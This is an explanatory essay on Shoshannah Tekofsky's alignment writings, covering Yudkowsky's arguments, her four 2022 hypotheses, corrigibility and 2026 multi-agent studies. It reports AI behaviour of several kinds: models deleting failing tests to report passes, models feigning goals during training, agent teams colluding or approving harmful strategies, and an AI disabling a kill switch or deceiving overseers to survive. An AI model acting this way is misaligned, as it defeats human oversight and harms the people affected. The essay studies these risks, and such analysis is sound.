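# Shoshannah Tekofsky's essays on AI agents, goals and alignment

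## The author, the essays and the ideas they rely on

Shoshannah Tekofsky is a computational psychologist who began writing about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, in 2022. Her essays are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task. She published them on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Since 2025 she and her colleagues at Sage have also reported on the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public view.

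### From video games to alignment

Tekofsky, who lives in the Netherlands, wrote her doctorate on player modelling, or building computer models of people from how they play video games. In her research agenda, *United We Align* (2023), she describes trying to predict players' demographic traits, personality and motivation outside the game from their behaviour in it. Researchers in the wider discipline, computational psychology, express human behaviour as algorithms and judge a model by how well it predicts what people do.

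Akash, who interviewed her for LessWrong in 2022, also says she has a master's in "computer science and ancient technology". "Ancient" is probably a transcription error for "agent", since agent technology, the study of software that acts on its own, would fit the rest of her career better.

She turned towards alignment because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay of more than forty numbered points on why AGI would probably kill everyone. She reasoned that either Yudkowsky was wrong and there was no problem, or he was right and she had to rethink her priorities. This leaves out the many cases in which he is wrong about the odds but the problem is still serious. When a reader pointed that out, she answered that even a 10% chance of her children or grandchildren dying this way was too high for her.

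She started part-time, and spent a month of that summer in Berkeley, California, where many alignment researchers work. It is unclear which training programme she took part in, if any. In *United We Align* she mentions her own "upskilling period" and lists SERI-MATS, Refine, AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS as schemes that bring new people into the field, but does not say that she attended any of them. She wrote her July 2022 post after a month of sporadic reading. Two researchers, Leon Lang and Jan Kirchner, discussed the ideas with her and pointed her to related papers.

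The order of the texts matters, because she wrote the earliest of them before she knew the literature, and did so on purpose:

- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*. Tekofsky must have read it almost at once, given that her month of reading was over by the start of July.
- **2 July 2022:** Tekofsky posts *Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment*, which puts forward four ideas for making an AI safe.
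- **About September 2022:** Akash interviews her, three months after she began.
- **2023, March at the earliest:** Tekofsky posts *United We Align*, on the problem-solving ability of people working together. She tries out one of its ideas on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March.
- **From 2025:** Tekofsky and her colleagues report on the AI Village.

### Six terms and one robot

Suppose someone buys a household robot and tells it to keep the living room tidy.

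The robot is an **AI agent** if it chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. The robot does this when it looks for things that are out of place, puts them away and checks the result. A program that only sorts photographs of rooms into tidy and untidy is not an agent. The robot's architecture is its parts, such as its camera, its memory and the model that picks its next move, and how they connect.

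**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system's behaviour consistently aims at some outcome. One way to see it is to obstruct the system. If a robot is putting books in a cupboard and someone shuts the door, a robot with little goal-directedness keeps pushing books against it. A more goal-directed robot opens the door or finds a shelf.

A **reward function** is the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training. The makers might give the robot one point for every minute in which a camera shows a clear floor, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Two things can go wrong, and people often confuse them. First, the score is not the same as tidiness, so a robot that sweeps everything under the sofa gets full points. This is called Goodharting, which means optimising a measure of success until it no longer tracks the success it stood for. Tekofsky told Akash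 that it was one of the first problems to catch her attention. Second, the reward function need not be the robot's goal. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and robots that aim at a tidy room, a clear floor or a contented owner may all behave alike in the house where they learned, but differently in another one.

The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. For example, a more intelligent cleaning robot would tidy better, but its intelligence alone would not make it care whether it harmed a pet hamster. In *United We Align*, Tekofsky takes the thesis to mean that motivation is uncorrelated with intelligence. She regards this as the root of much of the alignment problem, because if the two were related, people could use the relation to direct an AI as they wanted. Her wording goes further than the thesis,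 which is only about which combinations are possible. Some goals might still be far more likely than others in intelligent machines because of how people train them.

**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to take the same steps. A robot told to tidy and a robot told to guard the cat will both fail if the battery runs out or someone switches them off, so each has a reason to secure electricity and keep running, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. This is the main reason to expect conflict with a system that can plan better than its owners.

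**Corrigibility** is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. A robot tidying a room has a reason to resist being switched off halfway, because it then can't finish. Researchers have looked for designs that remove this reason. In Stuart Russell's approach, the robot is unsure what its owner wants and treats the owner's attempt to switch it off as evidence about that. Another approach is myopia. An agent that never gives up reward now for reward later has no motive to disable a switch in advance. Tekofsky first defined a corrigible AI, in July 2022, as one that is better than people at solving their problems but not at interpreting their goals. This definition is close to Russell's approach and leaves out myopia.

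An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds. A robot that throws out a bundle of old letters because it mistook them for waste paper is aligned in this sense, even though it did its job badly.

### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky assumes that his readers already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for perfect values. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argues that nobody is on course to do it in time and at the first attempt.

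Tekofsky never answered the list point by point. Her interview with Akash, in which she described the problem in her own words, is the best guide to what she took from it. She said that people do not know what goal to give an AI. They also have to convey the goal without the AI misunderstanding it, and then make sure that the AI is attached to the real goal and does not fool them into believing the job is done. Competition between developers limits the time available, and people will learn whether all this worked only once the AI is superhuman, when it is too late to go back.

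The last of these is the centre of Yudkowsky's case. If a robot of limited ability breaks a vase, its makers can retrain it, but he argues that above some level of ability a mistake removes the people who would do the retraining. He attributes nearly all of the danger to this "first critical try". The time limit adds to the danger. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so restraint among the leaders would achieve little beyond a delay.

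Training poses another problem. Developers can only train an AI in conditions where its errors do not kill them, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions it has never met. Yudkowsky doubts that it will, citing human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for the very exact target of passing on their genes, but this did not become humans' inner goal, and they invented contraception. He calls this the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and he is dismissive of people who think that the training of neural networks differs in ways that matter. Whether they are right matters a good deal, since one case is not much to generalise from.

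He thinks a better reward function would not solve the problem, because the reward signal passes through human beings, who make systematic errors and whom a capable system could deceive or replace. He adds that developers don't know how to direct a system's goals at things in the world rather than at its own sense data and rewards. For example, they don't know how to make the robot aim for a tidy room rather than a camera image of one.

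Tekofsky's doctoral work inferred people's motives from logs of their behaviour. A video game player has little reason to mislead a psychologist, but Yudkowsky argues that inferring motives from behaviour fails with a strategically aware AI, because it can choose its visible behaviour to mislead whoever is watching.

He also argues against the obvious solutions. He thinks human values are too complicated for anyone to succeed on the first try at building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection. A corrigible AI, which would let people shut it down, is difficult to build because of instrumental convergence: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow people to shut it down without seeking shutdown itself. He argues that having several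 AIs check one another would not help either, since sufficiently intelligent systems could strike bargains among themselves and leave the humans out.

Some points on Yudkowsky's list have held up better than others. *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reviewed the list and argued that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, because developers only have to get safely from each model to the next. A reader objected that this means trusting the system not to do anything drastic before its developers have caught up with its latest gain in ability, which is more or less Yudkowsky's original worry.

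Yudkowsky's unqualified claim that there is no known method for pointing a model's goals at the real world held up less well. One reader noted that earlier models more often deleted failing tests in order to report a pass, and that newer ones do this less, so developers evidently have some means of shifting a model's preferences towards the real outcome. The other person in the exchange was unpersuaded, and held that developers have no reliable way to steer what ends up inside a model. The two agreed on that narrower point, but still differed over whether aiming a model at the real world is a further difficulty. The evidence about deleted tests seems to count against Yudkowsky's claim, though it falls far short of showing that developers can choose a goal and install it.

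### A field without an agreed frame

Within her first month, Tekofsky learned that people in alignment described their field as pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a mature science has a paradigm. Alignment in 2022 had no such shared set of problems, methods and standards for what counts as an answer.

The specialists' opinions of each other's work show this. Yudkowsky wrote that the field could not recognise real progress if it took place. Ten days after Tekofsky's post, Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, reviewed a range of current research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and explained why he thought they neglected the central problem. For Soares, that problem was a sudden jump in an AI's capabilities, after which it would no longer be aligned. The specialists disagreed about whether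 their colleagues were working on the problem at all, which is a deeper disagreement than one about solutions within a shared frame.

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, partly because the field is pre-paradigmatic. It adds that even the concept of risk is poorly understood. The meaning of "alignment" is also disputed. In the comments under *United We Align*, one reader holds that an AI which builds a misaligned successor was never aligned. Another replies that it may have been aligned but not capable enough to avoid the mistake.

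Tekofsky saw this as an opportunity, because new ideas are worth more than usual when nobody yet knows how to think about a problem, and newcomers are a good source of them. But she noticed that the more she read, the harder it became to think of anything new. Her inexperience made her early ideas poor, but it also meant they owed little to what everyone else had read. So she decided to write them down straight away while she continued to study. She thought this was worth the trouble even if the chance that a bad idea of hers would prompt a good one in somebody more experienced was below 0.1%. A man whose advice she had sought told her to spend one or two years on the existing literature first, which she described to Akash as "absolutely backward".

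In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects little from brilliant people who come from fields with quick feedback, and he finds it hard to be hopeful about anyone who needed a persuasive argument before noticing the danger. Both doubts would apply to Tekofsky, because she came from a field where researchers can soon check a model's predictions against game logs, and his essay persuaded her of the danger.

Tekofsky told Akash that it is easier for the community to filter crazy ideas than to produce more of them. A more awkward objection, whatever her credentials, is that filtering requires standards, and a pre-paradigmatic field has few of them. Yudkowsky thought that neither the newcomers nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

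Tekofsky disliked it when researchers blamed their disagreements on differing intuitions, which she called "your feelings in a lab coat". Her rough standard was that an intuition could suggest where to look but had little place in an empirical argument until somebody had turned it into a hypothesis or given reasons for it.

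## Four early hypotheses about aligning an AI

Tekofsky's July 2022 post contains four proposals, each a few sentences long. She suggested giving an AI empathy, splitting AIs up so that they have to cooperate, threatening them with a kill switch, and working out what humanity wants before asking an AI to want it. She published them untested, before further study could make her ideas more like everyone else's.

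### Her case for newcomers' ideas

Tekofsky told Akash that many easy ideas in a young field go unexplored for social reasons. Everybody assumes somebody else is already working on the obvious ones. Sometimes the community has decided that an idea isn't smart, and nobody wants to disagree. Other ideas look ridiculous. She thought anyone able to work on alignment had a responsibility to explore what they could and worry less about their status.

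Her example was the discovery of imaginary numbers. As she remembered it from a video series, the first person to work them out found the idea so silly that he never published it, and others came across his notes a century or two later. In the usual account, however, Gerolamo Cardano calculated with square roots of negative numbers in a book he published in 1545, although he thought the result useless, and Rafael Bombelli published rules for such numbers within thirty years. This version supports her argument at least as well, since Cardano shared an idea that seemed silly and Bombelli made it work. But the example is still an idea that turned out to be right, and it doesn't show how many bad ideas people had to read to find it.

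Other advice to newcomers was mixed. *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts*, by another beginner, reports that many people recommend writing down naive hypotheses to develop one's thinking and get feedback. The writer benefits even if the hypotheses aren't new. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, however, advises beginners to draw on senior researchers' ideas, for example by replicating a paper and seeing what problems emerge.

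Tekofsky's case depends on novelty, but her own post is weak evidence for it. Readers soon connected her first idea with existing research. *AGI Ruin*, which she had read, already contained an objection to her second, and she took the third from the Cold War. People who have not read the alignment literature have still learned the same history as everyone else, so they may well arrive at the same few ideas. Her training in modelling people was probably a better source of new ideas than her inexperience, and that training shows most in the hypothesis about empathy.

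### Emotional empathy in the reward function

Tekofsky started from the claim that if you give humans absolute power, a small subset of them will actually care and will try to make everyone's life better "according to their own wishes". She wanted to know what trait these people have and whether developers could build it into an AGI's reward function. Her first candidate was emotional empathy, which ties one organism's reward system to another's.

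The AI's score would rise and fall with people's wellbeing. A household robot, for example, might get a point for every minute its owner is content, rather than for a clear floor. Its makers would then need a way to measure contentment, and the robot could game that measure too, perhaps by sedating the owner. Even if the measure were perfect, the robot might not adopt the owner's contentment as its goal.

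Two readers compared the idea with the work of Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AGI designs and wants to find out how the brain encodes human social instincts. His research addresses the step that Tekofsky left open. Another reader asked what neuroscientists know about how the brain implements empathy, and was told that they can say little about how it implements any experience. An engineer would need the rule by which signs of another person's pain become a signal that drives learning, but perhaps not an explanation of what the pain feels like. Nobody in the discussion offered such a rule.

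One reader also doubted the premise about absolute power, suspecting that power and values are not independent, so that a person who gains power may come to want different things. Another recalled a claim that power does not corrupt, but couldn't remember its source. An experiment that gave people great power would be unlikely to pass an ethics board, so somebody suggested studying winners of large lotteries to see whether they pursue their old goals on a larger scale or start trying to hold on to power. This would be a weak test, because lottery winners still have to obey the law and get along with their neighbours.

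Tekofsky conceded that her intuition might come from the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. She thought researchers had since refuted it. She hoped that intelligence correlated with a kindness that survives absolute power, but could not see how to test this. She argued that it hardly mattered how common such kindness was, as long as it existed and people could recreate it in an AGI.

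If this reply is right, it doesn't matter how rare the trait is, but the sceptics doubted that it exists. No human ruler has had absolute power in the relevant sense, since even dictators need soldiers and officials who obey them. A person who behaves kindly without such power might have the trait or might only be prudent. Developers would have the same problem with an AI, because they could not confirm that its empathy survives absolute power until it had that power.

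One reader thought this transfer was the most promising approach, because an AI that really cared about other beings would work out how to align itself. Tekofsky partly agreed, but pointed out that people who care about animals still make different decisions on their behalf. She asked what would happen if the AGI became a negative utilitarian, meaning that it prioritised reducing suffering, and sterilised everyone to spare humanity all future pain.

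In her example, the reward is minus the total amount of suffering, so its maximum is zero, which a world without people would reach. An AI could therefore maximise the reward by ending human life, and sterilisation would do this without hurting anyone not yet born.

The reader answered that this wouldn't be empathy, because ideal empathy means wanting others to get what they want, and most people do not want to be sterilised. Tekofsky's original phrase "according to their own wishes" suggests the same view. But a reward system tied to other people's pleasure and pain works differently from one that tracks their wishes, and the two can lead to different actions, as when a patient refuses a painkiller. The reader also accepted that people's desires conflict, so the AI would have to decide how much to help each person. Tekofsky concluded that the AGI would also have to be aligned with humanity,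 which is the subject of her fourth hypothesis.

### Separate AIs that have to cooperate

Her second proposal was to "silo" AGI by limiting each system's hardware and functions so that it couldn't change anything in the world without several other, independent AGIs. She compared this to dividing government into three branches to guard against corruption. For instance, one AI might design a machine while a second controlled the factory and a third controlled the money.

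This works only if no AI can get around the others, at least one of them can recognise a harmful plan from its own part of it, and their failures are independent. If three AIs each have a one in ten chance of agreeing to something harmful, and their errors are independent, all three will agree about one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and respond in the same way, the chance is closer to one in ten, and the extra two AIs add almost no protection. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems could bargain with one another and leave the humans out, which would defeat the approach even if the AIs had nothing in common at the start.

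There is some evidence against independence. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of research by Anthropic, reports that agents built on the same model tend to make the same key decisions. In experiments on price competition, agents could collude through public signals without communicating directly. The research also tested groups in which each agent held only some of the relevant facts, as siloed AIs would. Most of these groups struggled to combine what they knew, and accuracy reached about 85% at best, below what a single agent with all the facts could achieve.

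Two further studies from 2026 compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues used twelve tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, agents with different roles in a consultancy emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software tasks. One involved a news recommender, which could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the other involved a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

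With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the seven-point ethics scale for the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher, partly because they refused the job more often. They still scored 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

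The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, whereas a single agent handled the whole problem. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy.

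Tekofsky could reply that each of her AIs would be indispensable, so the others could not simply drop an objector from the mailing list. That difference is real, but it would only help with agents that object, and many of these agents never considered the question.

A better model did not reliably solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues repeated the work with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The GPT models they tried showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.

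In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause and a remedy. Their standard team had one manager, who split up the work, and eight coders, who could not message one another. They ran it on five Claude models, with about thirty runs for most combinations of model and set-up. In the sepsis task, the agents had to build a classifier that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the classifier had to select at least 27 patients for treatment to meet the safety goal. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

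Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a version of the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's ability or its results on the other task.

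Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete classifier, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After they controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

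The remedies are awkward for Tekofsky's proposal. Peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most effective remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file in it. This restored good behaviour by giving one agent the broad view and the power that a silo is meant to take away.

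These experiments do not test her idea directly. The agents shared a goal and a model, and the researchers were studying whether division of labour preserves good behaviour, while she wanted it to block bad behaviour. The closest case is a variation in which Shen and colleagues told some of the agents to ignore ethics. The ethics score rose with the proportion of well-behaved members, so a single refusal was not enough to protect the team.

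Agents with different users have also done badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings with shared resources, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group fared worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. A stalled team is harmless, which might suit a design meant to prevent dangerous action, but its owners would soon want to remove whatever was slowing it down.

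### A kill switch for humans and AI

Tekofsky's third hypothesis proposed treating AGI "like the next cold war". People would build a perfect kill switch, which would blow up everything within reach of humans and AGI after any massive failure, as judged by humans. She presumably included the humans because an AI that had spread through the world's computers would be hard to destroy separately. Their deaths would add to the threat only if the AI cared about them.

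The first case is an AI that values its survival, or needs to survive to achieve something else. Continued cooperation is worth C to this AI, a successful takeover is worth G, and destruction is worth nothing. If the switch goes off with probability p after a takeover attempt, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × G on average, and the threat deters the AI only if this is less than C. So p has to be above 50% when a takeover is worth twice as much as cooperation, and above 99% when it is worth a hundred times as much.

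Such an AI would have a strong reason to lower p before it tried anything. It could try to disable the switch, or deceive the people who decide what counts as a massive failure. It might also doubt that they would kill themselves and their children. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but then a false alarm would kill everyone. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%.

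An AI that is indifferent to its own destruction can't be deterred this way. Instrumental convergence suggests that such AIs would be unusual, but an AI might care only about something it can finish before the explosion. The negative utilitarian AGI from Tekofsky's exchange about empathy would even have a reason to set off the switch, because doing so would bring about the world without suffering that it wanted.

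Even if the threat usually works, the switch would also cause extinction after some massive failures that many people would otherwise survive. The switch helps humanity most against an AI that wants to live, cannot tamper with the mechanism and believes the threat, which is a lot to assume about a system that people have failed to align.

### Humanity's own values

The fourth hypothesis was that alignment seems intractable because humans are inconsistent, so any formula describing what they want will be inconsistent too. Tekofsky proposed to solve AI alignment by first working out "what humanity's alignment actually is". One reader found the phrase strange and suggested that she meant humanity's values, or its collective utility function, a single scale that ranks outcomes for humanity as a whole.

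Such a scale may not exist, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three futures from best to worst. Anna ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. A different rule, such as one that measures how strongly each person feels, can break the circle, but people also disagree about which rule to use, and that is a question of values that more research into human psychology would not settle.

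When Akash interviewed her, Tekofsky was still asking whether there are universal human values and what it means for humanity to flourish. Much of what she read was about aligning an AI with any goal at all, but she thought researchers only had to solve the problem for the goals people want an AGI to have. Nobody wants a paperclip factory, for example, so they wouldn't need to solve for that. This would reduce the number of cases, but it makes the fourth hypothesis more urgent, because someone first has to say which goals people want.

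A commenter under *A case for AI alignment being difficult* thinks part of the work is already done, since language models have a very good understanding of human values as expressed in language, and existing training methods make their output fit those values reasonably well. But models also learn people's disagreements about values from human writing. The commenter called the values that OpenAI and Anthropic had selected "generic corporate wokeness", which suggests that the companies chose among human values rather than discovering a common set.

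### Corrigibility as a limit on an AI's reasoning

Below the four hypotheses, Tekofsky tentatively defined corrigibility as an AI being "dumber than us at interpreting our goals". She thought the problem was how to constrain the AI's thinking about those goals.

An AI can have a reason to defer to a person when it is unsure what that person wants, as an example from Stuart Russell's approach shows. A robot is about to throw out a pile of old paper. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants this, which would gain it 10 points, and a 40% chance that the pile contains treasured letters, which would lose it 10. Going ahead gains it 2 points on average, and switching itself off gains it 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows what is in the pile, it gains 10 points in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, for an average of 6. So the robot has a reason not to disable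 its off switch. Once it is certain that the owner wants the paper gone, it gains nothing by waiting.

Researchers call this approach cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* notes that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI behaves corrigibly in a simple CIRL game, and that others soon found assumptions under which the proof fails. One of them, Ryan Carey (2018), constructed cases in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* where programmers' errors in the reward function remove the AI's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The robot might be sure about the letters because somebody programmed it badly.

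Tekofsky's wording at least points to a further difficulty. Every correction teaches the robot something about its owner, so over time it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. Permanently limiting its understanding of goals would prevent this, but the robot would then keep misreading its instructions, and those mistakes would do more damage the more capable it was.

A reader replied that her interpretation was too narrow because it left out myopia. A robot that never gives up immediate reward for later reward could leave its off switch alone, no matter how well it understood its owner. This is a sound counterexample to her definition, but myopia has its own open problems, and such a robot might still disable the switch if doing so brought an immediate reward.

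A later proposal by Max Harms also doesn't rely on the AI's ignorance. According to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Harms wants to train AI to be corrigible as its only objective, with no moral values alongside it. Harms argues that earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that this goal gave the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Tekofsky's definition has the same structure as those approaches, since her AI still pursues people's goals and defers only because it understands those goals poorly.

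### Personality and views on AI risk

Tekofsky ends the post by asking whether researchers who are optimistic about AGI differ from pessimistic ones in personality or cognitive traits, as people with different political views do. If so, personality could confound predictions of AI risk, since a forecast might partly reflect the forecaster's temperament.

A survey could easily look for such a correlation, but it would not show who was right. Anxious people might exaggerate the danger, cheerful people might overlook it, and some traits might lead people to study the subject for longer. Tekofsky's reaction suggests that temperament also affects what people do with a forecast. In the comments she said that her type of brain treats a hopeless scenario as a call to drop everything and look for a solution. A reader replied that the choice of scenario also matters, because it may be better to work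 on problems people have a good chance of solving than on the hardest case, where the chance is negligible. The same reader wondered whether choosing the more solvable problems would be like looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

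## Goals and human cooperation as guides to AI design

By the time Akash interviewed her, Tekofsky had switched from following her curiosity to working on the alignment problem from the top down. She asked what people want from an AI and what has to go right before they get it. In 2023 she also proposed studying why people help one another, in case engineers could copy the mechanism in AI.

### From choosing a goal to getting it right the first time

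In one of Tekofsky's examples, people want an AI to put a rocket on Mars. They first have to choose this goal from many possible ones, then explain it so that the AI doesn't misunderstand, because an AI that crashed the rocket into Mars would still have followed the instruction literally. Tekofsky saw a separate problem in stopping the AI from fooling people into believing that the rocket had arrived. She called this making the AI "attached to the actual goal".

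The people in charge can judge success only through telemetry, photographs and reports, and they reward the AI when these look right. Tekofsky pointed out that any such signal can be Goodharted.

Goodharting can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a simulation scores rocket designs, and each score is the design's true quality plus an unrelated error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI tries 100 designs and picks the top scorer, the winner will on average score about 3.5 and have a true quality of about 1.8. With 10,000 designs, the winner will score about 5.4 and have a true quality of about 2.7. The longer search finds a better design, but its score overstates its quality by more. The problem is much worse if the error has no natural limit, as when an AI can rewrite the telemetry and get a perfect score without building a rocket.

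Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in current models, in which the apparent quality of their work is improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check. Having a second copy of the model review the work helps, but only to a limited extent.

Deception during training requires more of the AI, which must have a goal of its own and know that it is in training. Tekofsky described an AI that pretends to have the intended goal throughout training because this earns it reward, then pursues its own goal once it is deployed. Like Yudkowsky, she also worried that good behaviour in safe training environments might not carry over to the outside world.

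The value of running more tests on an AI depends almost entirely on how well it can recognise them. Suppose developers think there is a one in ten chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model would pass every test. If a deceptive model would recognise every test and pass it too, the chance is still one in ten after a thousand passes. If a deceptive model would instead have an independent 1% chance of failing each test, a thousand passes would reduce the chance that the model is deceptive to about 1 in 200,000.

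*Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft essay on AI safety, adds that deceiving people can help achieve an objective, and that this is a fact about the world rather than about the AI. If so, developers cannot solve the problem just by finding and deleting a wish to deceive, because an AI without one could still discover that a misleading report gets the rocket funded.

Tekofsky doubted that developers would have time to solve all this before their one attempt at a superhuman AI. She argued that if the careful companies agree to stop, less careful ones will build AGI, and if somebody stops those too, criminals or malicious governments will.

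People disagree about how much they can safely learn before that attempt. In *A Simple Alignment Typology* (2023), Tekofsky sorted views on alignment into five groups. Sceptics do not expect AGI soon enough to matter, humanists think people will solve alignment fairly easily, and fatalists think there is no point in trying. She thought most people on LessWrong were empiricists or rationalists, who agree that the problem is hard and that AGI will come soon. Empiricists want to experiment as they go, accepting some risk from making AI more capable. Rationalists want to work out as much as they can before anyone takes that risk.

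A commenter, Dan H, objected that plenty of empirical work reduces risk without making AI much more capable, such as looking for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, or discouraging models from gaining more power than they need. Tekofsky asked whether anyone doing such work thought it could solve the whole of alignment, and got no answer. Her question was reasonable, but the objection to her description of empiricists still stands.

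### Solving only for wanted goals

Tekofsky hoped to narrow the problem by solving it only for the goals that people want an AGI to have. A shutdown mechanism that fails for some goals might work for every goal on a short list. Mathematicians often narrow problems in a similar way, since a theorem that is false for functions in general may be true for smooth ones.

Instrumental convergence makes it difficult to keep the list short. Suppose the rocket has a 90% chance of reaching Mars, and seizing a power station would raise this to 95%. An AI whose only goal is to get the rocket to Mars has a reason to seize the station, even though the rocket is exactly what people asked for. To remove that reason, the goal would have to penalize the seizure by more than 5% of the value of the whole mission. It would also have to penalize every other shortcut that people would object to, so writing down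 what they really want takes a long time.

Tekofsky's example of a goal nobody needs to solve for, the paperclip factory, is also unfortunate, because writers on AI risk use paperclips to stand for an aim that an AI acquires by accident or takes to an extreme. Leaving paperclips off the list of intended goals doesn't stop training from producing some equally useless goal. Her shortcut therefore works only once developers know how to give an AI the goal they chose, which was the harder part of her own account.

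The suggestion may be more useful as advice about which tasks to hand over first. An AI with one afternoon and a fixed budget has less to gain from extra resources than one with an open-ended task, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off before the afternoon is over.

### Six months of exploration

In December 2022, Tekofsky announced that she would spend six months studying AI alignment on a research grant. She worried that social approval might gradually change what she was trying to do. *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022) gives the example of an online performer who began as a vegan violinist. His viewers cheered him on to eat more and more on camera, until he no longer cared about health, veganism or the violin. She thought the rewards had changed his values as well as his behaviour.

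Her defence was to write down in advance how she meant to work. She would publish unfinished ideas, explore new paths and keep the whole problem in view. A reader, Gunnar Zarncke, found it interesting that she was trying to align herself, and asked, "What is aligning what with what?" In alignment, one party usually sets the goal and another pursues it, but here Tekofsky was setting goals in December for herself to pursue in May.

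She also estimated her odds of success, though she called the numbers a way to convey her intuitions. If she aimed for new paths, she gave herself a 10% chance of finding a useful new one and a 10% chance of ending up on a useful familiar one. If she followed existing research, the chances were 1% and 80%. If dead ends are worthless, exploring is the better choice only when a useful new path is worth at least about eight times as much as a useful familiar one. But Tekofsky valued dead ends that nobody had explored as highly as useful familiar work, which lowers that threshold to about two times. Her strategy therefore depends heavily on whether other researchers learn from the failures she records.

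She collected seven essays from this period in *Research Journals*, including *Loose Threads on Intelligence* and *Optimizing Human Collective Intelligence to Align AI*. She combined the subjects of these two essays in her research agenda.

### Intelligence as optimisation

In *United We Align*, Tekofsky notes that intelligence has at least nine competing definitions. She avoids the dispute by using the word for skill at mathematical optimisation, meaning the selection of the best option from a set by some criterion. If the options form a set A, and a function f gives each of them a score, the optimiser looks for the option x in A with the highest f(x). She calls this a working hypothesis and gives intelligence four properties:

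- **Motivation** is its direction, or what counts as best. In the formula, this is f.
- **Generality** is the depth of the patterns that the optimiser can learn and use.
- **Type** is the algorithm that does the optimising, which may be human or artificial. The distinction will disappear once engineers can recreate the algorithms of the brain.
- **Collectivity** is the extent to which the optimiser consists of separate intelligent parts, as a group of people does.

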